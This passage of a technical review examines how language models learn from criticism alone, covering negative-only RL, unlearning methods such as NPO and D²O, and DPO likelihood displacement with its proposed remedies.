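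- Zhu and colleagues split each batch of answers into 4 updates, and Tang and colleagues split theirs into 16. By the last few updates the answers no longer come from the current model, and penalties on old answers tend to run away.
- Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, long enough for the late decline that Zhu and colleagues reported.
- Zhu and colleagues added a small entropy bonus to every run, and Tang and colleagues used none.

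Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Some Qwen models have also memorised test problems. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60 percent of each AMC23 problem, it completed a third of them word for word, while Llama completed none. They doubt that memorisation explains the odd results with Qwen, because both models improved even with random rewards on two kinds of puzzle that the models were good at and had not memorised. That evidence concerns random rewards, though, not negative-only training.

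### Criticism in the presence of praise

Developers normally use both signals, and criticism may have a different effect when combined with praise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, collected the answers that a model gave at the end of training, then calculated whether each part of the update at earlier checkpoints made those answers more or less likely. When a model trained on criticism alone, the criticism steadily made its eventual answers more likely. In PPO and GRPO, praise made those answers more likely and criticism made them less likely. Criticism in these methods seems to offset praise and keep the model open to other answers, so an explanation of how models learn from criticism alone may not apply to ordinary training.

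Praise doesn't always narrow the range of a model's answers. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO's praise keeps entropy higher than plain REINFORCE's praise does, while GRPO's criticism makes entropy fall faster. A likely reason is that GRPO's baseline gives the larger advantage to whichever kind of answer is rarer. Praising an improbable choice tends to raise entropy, while penalising one tends to lower it.

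Some evidence suggests that targeting specific parts of an answer helps criticism more than praise. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to the parts of an answer that appear to matter most. Applying these weights only to wrong answers gave the highest peak accuracy, 58.9 percent on Qwen3-4B and 62.0 percent on Qwen3-8B, while applying them only to correct answers consistently did worse. The weights were concentrated on a few steps in wrong answers but spread out in correct ones.

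### Code and medical questions

Results outside mathematics are mixed. In *ResRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with GRPO and, separately, with a method they call negative sample reinforcement. In their mathematics tests, this method was Weighted-REINFORCE, so the model probably did not learn only from failures. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, the model trained this way earned a rating of 1,341, compared with 1,268 for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it averaged 32.8 percent, compared with 39.5 for GRPO and 30.5 before training.

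Their explanation is that heavy criticism also suppresses the sound steps that wrong answers share with correct ones. Their method reduces the penalty on tokens whose internal representations resemble those of tokens from correct answers. It raised the LiveCodeBench average to 43.2 percent and the Codeforces rating to 1,470, while still multiplying praise by 0.1. This supports their explanation, since the main change was how the penalty was distributed across tokens.

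In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied questions without a single correct answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on two Chinese datasets of medical consultations. They scored each answer on its format, its overlap with a reference answer, its relevance as rated by a neural network, and its reasoning as rated by an AI judge. Answers that scored at or above their group's average counted as good, and the rest counted as bad. Entropy and length changed as they had in mathematics.

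Which method did best depended on the quality measure. On the dataset with the larger trade-off, positive-only training scored 0.783 with the AI judge, GRPO 0.649, and negative-only training 0.544. But negative-only training scored highest on relevance and on overlap with the reference answers.

Zeng and colleagues also varied the weights and concluded that criticism should count five times as much as praise. On the urology dataset, this ratio raised the overlap score from 0.301 to about 0.336. But two runs that both gave praise five times the weight of criticism differed by 0.028, nearly as much as that gain. On the other dataset, training on criticism alone scored higher than the recommended ratio. Giving praise less weight than criticism may help, but the exact ratio is doubtful.

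### When old answers make criticism too strong

All of these experiments used answers from a fairly recent version of the model. Large training systems often generate answers on some machines while other machines update the model, so answers can be out of date by the time the model learns from them. *ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how criticism can then outweigh praise even though the advantages in each group still sum to zero.

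In one simple loss, each answer contributes its advantage multiplied by S, the average negative log-probability of its tokens under the current model. Suppose half the answers to a problem are correct, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the current model gives each token in the correct answers a probability of 74 percent, their S is 0.3. If it gives each token in the old wrong answers a probability of 5 percent, their S is 3. Criticism then contributes ten times as much to the loss as praise.

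ASymPO divides each answer's loss by its own S, treated as a constant, which makes the losses on the two sides equal. But training follows the gradient, where the original imbalance was smaller than in the loss. By the softmax formula, the push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − π(y), which is 0.26 for the correct answers and 0.95 for the wrong ones. After the division, the pushes are 0.86 and 0.32, so praise is now stronger than criticism. The division also makes the push from criticism shrink as an answer becomes less likely, which it did not do before, and stops the push from praise from fading as an answer approaches certainty.

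Liu and colleagues trained three models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on 4,000 MATH problems. All three collapsed when trained with the simple loss. ASymPO prevented the collapse, and the models averaged 37.0, 31.7 and 45.1 percent on six mathematics tests. With GRPO, which requires recording each token's probability when it is generated, they averaged 37.5, 30.8 and 45.5 percent. Multiplying criticism by 0.2 also prevented the collapse and scored almost as well.

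That is the opposite of the advice from the other experiments:

| Study | Answers | Praise : criticism | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Mathematics, fresh | 1 : 10 | This ratio and each signal alone |
| Zeng and colleagues | Medical, fresh | 1 : 5 | 20 : 1 to 1 : 20, and each signal alone |
| Tang and colleagues | Mathematics, fairly fresh | 1 : 2 | 5 : 1 to 1 : 5, and each signal alone |
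| Liu and colleagues | Mathematics, out of date | 5 : 1 | This ratio and equal weights |

The reversal probably comes from the age of the answers, since only fresh answers limit how often training penalizes the same mistake. The best ratio of praise to criticism may also change during training, since Decugis and colleagues found that the gains from extra criticism faded. Zeng and colleagues tried adjusting the ratio automatically by lowering the weight on praise whenever entropy fell, but their average score was 0.664, barely above the 0.662 from negative-only training.

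### Automatic checks and human approval

None of these signals came from people. Formulas and other models scored even the medical answers. Zhu and colleagues warn that their clean division into praise and criticism depends on this. A wrong sum is wrong regardless of the other answers, but a reward model's score usually counts as praise or criticism only relative to the batch average.

The difference also affects when criticism ends. Negative-only training on a mathematics problem stops once the model no longer makes mistakes on it, and Zhu and colleagues consider this one of the method's main protections against overfitting. Under a relative standard, some answers fall below average unless all scores are equal, so criticism can continue even when every answer is good. Zeng and colleagues used a relative standard, and in their negative-only runs entropy kept rising until training became unstable.

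## Can a model be trained only on what it should not say?

A model can learn from criticism alone, but the methods that leave it usable all include some other signal about what to keep. In the reasoning experiments, the model wrote the penalised answers itself, so the penalties stopped once it stopped making mistakes. That safeguard is missing when developers want a model to stop producing a fixed body of text.

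### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing specific information from a trained model, such as someone's private details, a copyrighted book or knowledge useful for making weapons. The unwanted examples form the forget set, and the rest of the training data forms the retain set. Ideally, the result would match a model trained only on the retain set, but retraining from scratch usually costs too much.

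A standard test is TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this set. Researchers finetune a model on all 200, try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of them, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on those authors.

### Why gradient ascent collapses

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by minimising the average of log π(y) over the forget set. The update from criticism doesn't shrink as an answer becomes less likely, so an example the model has already forgotten keeps changing the parameters as strongly as before, and the model depends on the same parameters for everything else it does.

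In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests with Llama-2-7B-chat, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero. The model briefly became more like one that had never seen the authors it was meant to forget, then lost that resemblance too. In the 1 percent task, gradient ascent did best at the sixth update and declined drastically afterwards. Stopping early would help, but the best point to stop varied between tasks with no discernible pattern.

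Automatic measures of forgetting can fail to detect the collapse. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a small Llama model trained with gradient ascent about the professions of an invented author's parents. The model repeated the word "always" over and over. Three standard measures gave this answer a perfect score because it had nothing in common with the original answer.

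### A penalty that fades

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), starts from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which compares how far training has moved the preferred and rejected answers from the reference model. Leaving out the preferred answer gives this loss for a rejected answer y:

(2/β) · log(1 + (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β)

The reference model π_ref is the model before unlearning, and β is a positive constant that determines how soon the penalty fades. Write u for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is 0 at the start and falls as the answer becomes less likely. The loss is then (2/β) · log(1 + exp(βu)), and its derivative with respect to u is

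(2/β) · β · exp(βu) / (1 + exp(βu)) = 2σ(βu)

Since π_ref never changes, u has the same gradient as log π(y). The gradient of the loss is therefore

2σ(βu) · ∇ log π(y)

Gradient ascent uses the same formula without the weight 2σ(βu). For any one example, both methods update the model in the same direction, but NPO makes smaller updates as the answer becomes less likely.

| u | Probability compared with the start | Weight, gradient ascent | Weight, NPO with β = 1 | Weight, NPO with β = 0.1 |
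|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 37% | 1 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| −2 | 14% | 1 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 1 | 0.013 | 0.76 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.54 |

As β approaches 0, βu also approaches 0 and the weight approaches 2σ(0) = 1 for every u, so the update approaches gradient ascent. The loss approaches (2/β) · log 2 + u, where the first term is huge but doesn't affect the gradient.

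β matters more for long answers, because u is the sum of the changes in log-probability across all the tokens. If each of 50 tokens becomes 10 percent less likely, u is −5.3, and with β = 1 the weight is about 0.01.

NPO's loss can't fall below zero, whereas gradient ascent's has no lower limit. Even so, NPO never completely stops lowering log π(y). Suppose an update at full weight lowers log π(y) by 0.01. Gradient ascent then takes 500 updates to reach u = −5 and 1,000 to reach −10, while NPO with β = 1 takes about 7,600 and 1.1 million. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, a simple classifier, when the examples have little in common. In that setting, the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. The proof is only a guide for language models, whose training examples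 overlap far more.

### How much NPO can make a model forget

On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting with a statistical test of whether the model's responses to the forget set differ from those of the retrained model. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. In the 5 percent task, only versions of NPO passed that threshold. In the 10 percent task, only NPO with a retain loss, meaning ordinary training on the retain set at the same time, passed it while preserving most of the model's general ability.

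That combination was also the only one to pass when the model had to forget 20 or 30 percent of the authors. At 50 percent its p-value fell to about 0.001, but multiplying the retain loss by 5 raised it back above the 0.05 needed to pass. A multiplier of 12 worked even at 90 percent.

A high p-value shows only that the test found no difference, and the 1 percent task has just 40 questions. The comparison between methods is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues took each method's results from the epoch with its best forgetting score. This favours unstable methods such as gradient ascent, but NPO still did better.

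The retain loss, which is praise for other text, also improved forgetting. In the 10 percent task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 increased both general ability and the p-value, though a weight of 5 made forgetting worse again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the facts. The model then gives fluent but wrong answers, much as the retrained model does.

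### Criticism from people, examples from the model

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) wanted to make a model less harmful in general, using only the answers that people had rejected. They argue that the preferred answers in safety datasets are too noisy to imitate, since some are toxic. When they dropped the preferred answers from DPO, they got the same loss as NPO, apart from a constant factor, but they found that training with this loss damaged the model.

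Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), fills the gap with K answers sampled from the model itself. For a rejected answer y⁻ and samples y₁ to y_K, the loss is

−log σ((β/K) · Σ log(π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)) − α · log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)))

Training raises the average log-probability of the samples and lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer. Averaging over 11 samples dilutes the effect of any bad sample. Duan and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with about 14,000 prompts, using reward models to score harmfulness and helpfulness.

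| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | GPT-4 preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| NPO-type loss, no samples | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO on human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D²O, samples drawn without instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

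Much of the improvement came from extra instructions, including moral ones, that Duan and colleagues gave the model when sampling answers. Without these instructions, D²O left the model almost as harmful as before (last row). People supplied only criticism, but the model also learned by imitating the answers it gave when told to behave well.

Better examples mainly improved helpfulness. In a test on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, Duan and colleagues added good answers that GPT-4o had helped to select. Helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35.

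### An anchor that contains the praise

The derivation by Abdolmaleki and colleagues explains why their method needs a KL term to learn from rejected answers alone. Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer with probability B. The ideal policy is the reference model with its bad answers removed, and one way to approach it is to imitate the good answers. A developer who has labels only for the bad ones can get the same average by subtraction:

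(1 − B) · E_good[log π(y)] = E_ref[log π(y)] − B · E_bad[log π(y)]

The average over all the reference model's answers, E_ref[log π(y)], equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. Dividing by B gives the quantity to maximise:

−E_bad[log π(y)] − (1/B) · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Unlike the usual KL penalty in RLHF, which averages over the policy's own answers, this one averages over the reference model's answers, so it rewards the policy for continuing to give them. Penalising the bad answers cancels that reward for them. When the KL penalty's weight is exactly 1/B, combining it with criticism is equivalent to praising the good answers, even though nobody has identified them. With a smaller weight, training can keep pushing some bad answers down without limit.

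In practice, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/B with a tunable constant. When they trained on rejected answers alone, they usually set it to 2, the exact value of 1/B when half of the answers are bad, as in most of their experiments. On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run, learning from rejected actions needed a constant above 1. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model also learned from only the two answers in every four that a reward model scored lowest, but it learned faster from all four.

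The largest effect came from a robot-stacking task with 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad. Imitating all of them earned an average reward of 24. Abdolmaleki and colleagues then labelled the actions in 40,000 of the attempts as good or bad. Imitating only the good actions raised the reward only to 27 because there were too few of them. Imitating everything while penalising the bad actions earned 77, and adding praise for the good ones raised it to 93. The researchers had arranged the data to make this effect strong. Their method also needs an accurate value for the KL term. This is easier to get for a language model because a program can sum over the whole vocabulary at each token.

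| Method | What it uses besides criticism |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Nothing, so someone has to stop it in time |
| NPO | The reference model's probability for each bad answer and, for the best results, a retain set |
| D²O | The model's own answers, sampled under extra instructions |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues' method | A reference model or recorded behaviour to stay close to |

### What takes the place of a penalised answer

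A penalty doesn't specify a replacement, and the softmax tends to move probability to answers that were already likely. For a factual question, these are often rewordings of the same fact. Li and colleagues asked a model which language an invented author writes in. Before unlearning, it answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it answered "She mainly writes in English." The model still stated the fact, even though the probability of its original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, which counts as forgetting by that measure.

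To find out whether this was typical, Li and colleagues sampled other answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. The most likely ones were closest in meaning to the penalised answers, and they stayed as likely during NPO training. This is consistent with what Wang and colleagues found using NPO on TOFU: training on criticism alone steadily moves a model towards its eventual answers, but those answers aren't necessarily good. Li and colleagues' solution is to penalise the model's own most confident answers as well as the answer originally penalised.

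Forgetting can also be limited to the wording of the training questions. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, trained models to forget claims from scientific papers, then tested them with different questions about the same claims. NPO with a retain loss lowered OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on the training questions from 94.2 to 81.5 percent, but accuracy on the other questions went from 89.2 to 89.6 percent. Forgetting did carry over in some runs with Llama-3-8B, but those runs also did serious damage to the model's general knowledge. In one of them, accuracy on the other questions fell from 56.5 to 15.4 percent, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 64.8 to 47.3 percent.

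The opposite failure, losing too much, is clearest when the model has to act. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, trained a model to do simulated household tasks, then tried to make it avoid particular sequences of actions. For tasks that involved cleaning an object, NPO cut exact repetition of the forbidden sequences from 33.9 to 0.5 percent of attempts, but it also cut success on those tasks from 91.5 to 1.2 percent. Success on other kinds of task fell only from 87.3 to 85.6 percent, so NPO had prevented a general collapse but destroyed the model's ability to do the cleaning tasks. Most of the forbidden sequences had completed their task, and the training didn't show the model another way to do it.

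Shi and Wang's own method places each forbidden sequence in a GRPO group with the model's new attempts and gives it a lower reward than any of them. The method caps the resulting penalty and leaves the other attempts' advantages unchanged, so GRPO can still reinforce alternatives that work. Repetition fell to 1.4 percent, and success stayed at 88.4 percent.

The forbidden sequence had failed on 55 of the cleaning tasks, and after training the model succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts at them. Some of that gain probably came from trying again, because Shi and Wang selected those tasks based on one failed attempt at each.

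### Where NPO-type methods stand

SimNPO, a later method that builds on NPO's loss, drops the reference model and divides the answer's log-probability by its length. The penalty then fades according to how unlikely the answer's average token is now, instead of how far the whole answer's probability has fallen from its value under the reference model. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original model as a result and lose much of their general ability, even with a retain loss.

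Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, found no such loss on TOFU. They tuned each of eight methods with 27 runs on the 10 percent task. According to *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), evaluations usually test whether the model can still reproduce the material, whether an attacker can tell that the material was in the training data, and whether the model has kept its general ability. The table gives some of Dorna and colleagues' scores on these three measures. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and RMU changes the model's internal representations.

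| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | General ability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The retrained model scores only 0.31 for forgetting because it can still guess some answers, so a higher score is not necessarily better. GradDiff makes a model forget so aggressively that its behaviour on the forgotten text reveals that the text was in the training data. NPO probably has a milder form of the same problem. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which one low number can lower sharply. Li and colleagues left privacy out of their combined score, and NPO beat SimNPO by 0.58 to 0.47 on the same task with a model of the same size. None of these scores can establish that the knowledge is gone, because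 a model may retain knowledge that it no longer expresses.

Knowledge from pretraining seems harder to remove without damaging other knowledge than facts about invented authors. Li and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25 percent. NPO and SimNPO both lowered accuracy on these questions from 64 to 27 percent. Even with a retain loss, both also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58 to 44 percent. Adding a penalty on the model's own confident answers lowered biology accuracy to 26 percent and left MMLU accuracy at 54 percent. RMU, which doesn't work by penalising answers, did about as well, with 29 percent on biology and 55 percent on MMLU.

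## Why can a praised answer become less likely?

A praised answer can become less likely when training compares it with a similar rejected answer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs by making the praised answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It can do this while lowering the probability of both, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. The DPO update itself causes this drop, whereas praise can seem to backfire in people because ordinary performances tend to follow unusually good ones, an effect called regression to the mean.

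### The DPO loss

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, set out the derivation. DPO starts from the RLHF objective, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. For a given reward r, the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels and the policy can take the place of the reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

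−log σ(β(u⁺ − u⁻))

where u⁺ = log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since the start, and u⁻ is the same for the rejected answer. With β = 0.1, some examples are:

| Change in preferred, u⁺ | Change in rejected, u⁻ | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −2 | 4 | 0.51 |
| −2 | −6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| −20 | −60 | 40 | 0.02 |

In the third row, the preferred answer has only 14 percent of its original probability, yet the loss is the same as in the second row, where the answer has become seven times as likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that multiplying the probabilities of both answers by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, and that the remaining probability can go to any other answers, good or bad.

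In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the problem likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

### Training on one-word answers

To find out how little it takes to cause displacement, Razin and colleagues trained models on just one prompt per run, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first used supervised finetuning on the preferred tokens, then DPO. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

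| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Similar tokens that gained | Opposing or doubtful tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variant of "no" | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
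| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability moved to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which a user would hardly notice. Harmful falls occurred when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings. For example, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" could make it say "Yes".

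### Why similar answers fall together

Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so for a small step the change in log π(y⁺) is proportional to

‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

The first term is the effect of the praise and is never negative. The second is a side effect of the criticism. If the gradients overlap, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the preferred answer's. The preferred answer becomes less likely overall when the overlap exceeds ‖g⁺‖², which is possible only if g⁻ is longer than g⁺. A model that is nearly certain of the preferred answer easily meets this condition, because g⁺ is then close to zero. Supervised finetuning on the preferred answers produces such a model, although Razin and colleagues also saw displacement without it.

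The overlap comes from shared parameters. If each logit could move independently, a DPO step on one-token answers would raise the preferred logit, lower the rejected one and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred token would always become more likely. The squeezing effect can't explain the results in the table, because the side effects of praise and criticism on the other logits cancel.

In a real model, the logits depend on a hidden embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each token has its own vector, called an unembedding, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels.

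Suppose the vectors are (−3, 1) for "No", (−4, 0) for "Never" and (3, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1), which no longer points towards disagreement. Moving the hidden embedding half a unit along each coordinate changes the logits by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". Probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 then become 0.45, 0.02 and 0.53. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer. Real training also adjusts the tokens' vectors, which partly counteracts this effect.

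For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at each token matter too. From a simplified model of training, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. If S⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and S⁻ the same for the rejected answer, then

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

This score is the expression for the change in log π(y⁺) with its sign reversed and the gradients replaced by sums of embeddings, so a higher score predicts more displacement. The score is −‖S⁺‖² for unrelated answers with S⁺ · S⁻ = 0, and rises to +‖S⁺‖² when S⁻ points the same way as S⁺ but is twice as long. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer.

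Computing the CHES score takes one pass through the data and no training. The researchers used it to rank pairs from two public datasets, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-rated answers, the ranking exactly matched the severity of displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict severity, so similar wording is a poor guide to how similarly the model represents two answers.

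Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely, and that displacement appeared only with many pairs. They attribute displacement to interference between answers with related meanings. The two findings are compatible because a single pair causes displacement only if its own gradients overlap enough, while in a large dataset overlap with other pairs can also contribute.

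### A model that learned to refuse less

Displacement was most harmful when Razin and colleagues tried to make models refuse more unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to every prompt, then trained it to favor refusing over complying. When both answers refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. On the training prompts, the refusal rate instead fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts not used in training.

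The models already refused most requests, so for over 70 percent of the prompts both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs alone lowered the refusal rate, even though every preferred answer was a refusal. Training on pairs in which both answers complied also lowered it, which is less surprising because the preferred answers complied.

This experiment used models that were already fairly safe and data with many near-duplicates. DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that much of the displacement in that setting is harmless.

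### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked, but the rates dropped again when they kept more, so most of the data was unusable for this purpose. Two later papers propose ways to keep such pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports better results from a curriculum that controls when difficult pairs enter training than from two changes to the DPO loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses noisy pairs as comparisons to guide training, without applying the DPO loss to them directly.

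Another remedy adds a supervised term, −λ log π(y⁺), to the loss. It pushes up the preferred answer's probability regardless of the gap. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

A developer can also weaken the criticism by multiplying u⁻ in the loss by a factor f below 1, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) do in *DPO-Shift*. The change in the preferred answer's log-probability then becomes proportional to ‖g⁺‖² − f · g⁺ · g⁻, so a positive overlap reduces it less. The overlap was positive for 71 percent of the UltraFeedback test pairs. One pair in that dataset had "Female." as both the preferred and the rejected answer.

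With f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on preferred answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, which was therefore about 22 percent instead of 5. The quality of the model's own answers improved much less clearly. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that an AI judge scores from 1 to 10, only 7 of the 16 settings beat DPO for Llama 3-8B, and only 3 did for Qwen 2-7B. Llama with f = 0.95 scored slightly below DPO. Strengthening the criticism was far riskier, and with f = 1.05 Llama soon produced unreadable text.

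Pipano and colleagues instead replace the KL divergence in the objective DPO is derived from. Such divergences apply a function f to the ratio t = π(y)/π_ref(y). For KL, f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 0.37. The researchers proved that the DPO loss also fits a flawed objective that penalises movement only on answers in the dataset. If an answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the solutions to that objective cut the probability of answers in the dataset to 37 percent of the original or less. Preventing this requires an f that is lowest at t = 1 or above. Their method, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest at 1 and is nonconvex, meaning its graph doesn't curve upwards everywhere.

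Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using either DPO or SquaredPO, for four epochs (passes through the data). Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63 percent kept falling in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21 percent under SquaredPO. Preferred answers still lost some probability under SquaredPO. After four epochs, an AI judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's only 34.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for the SquaredPO model's, so SquaredPO prevented damage but barely improved the model.

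Part of SquaredPO's benefit probably comes from making smaller changes. With the paper's setting of β = 0.01, and with the preferred answer's log-probability unchanged, DPO has to lower the rejected answer's log-probability by 200 before the number inside σ reaches 2. SquaredPO has to lower it by about 4.

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines direct praise for the preferred answer with a penalty that grows when tokens in the rejected answer become too unlikely. Another term widens the gap between the answers but switches off once the gap is wide enough. On MT-Bench, SLIME beat DPO with all three models tested, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Gemma3-4B scored 6.15 with SLIME and 5.15 with DPO. Removing the direct praise lowered SLIME's score to 5.21, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. The advantage was less clear on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where the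 margins of error overlapped and DPO scored higher with Llama3.2-3B. SLIME also has seven settings to tune.

### The same effect in group-based training

GRPO compares a group of the model's own answers to the same question, so correct and incorrect answers often share most of their steps. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how one update changed the likelihood of the correct answers in each group, resetting the model before the next question. Some correct answers became barely more likely and others became less likely, an effect they call lazy likelihood displacement. When they left the incorrect answers out of the update, many of the gains were several times larger.

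The worst-affected questions had incorrect answers that were nearly right. One question was how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. The incorrect answer listed the primes correctly and used the right method, but left 29 out of the final set. GRPO penalised every token in it, including "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which the correct answer also needed.

Dropping criticism did not improve accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1 percent on five mathematics tests with GRPO and 39.8 percent with praise alone, even though praise alone generally raised the probability of sampled correct answers more. The researchers' method, which reduces the penalty on tokens that most harm correct answers, averaged 41.9 percent. Most of its 0.8-point gain over GRPO came from one extra problem on a 30-problem test, but it also beat GRPO in their other four comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

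The effect can be much more serious in models that use tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In one run, the probability of correct answers began to decline at about step 60, while the reward was still rising. The probability fell sharply after about step 120, and training later collapsed. By step 140, around 60 percent of the incorrect attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt. GRPO was therefore penalising many good searches because of later mistakes.

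The proposed remedy penalises any update that lowers the total probability of an action, such as a search, in an answer with a neutral or positive advantage. The penalty prevented the collapse at full strength, but at a twentieth of that strength it only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. With the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.480 on seven question-answering tests, compared with 0.350 at GRPO's best point before collapse. This is good evidence that falling probabilities contribute to the collapse, though limiting how much training can change the model might help for other reasons too.

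### Do early lessons fade?

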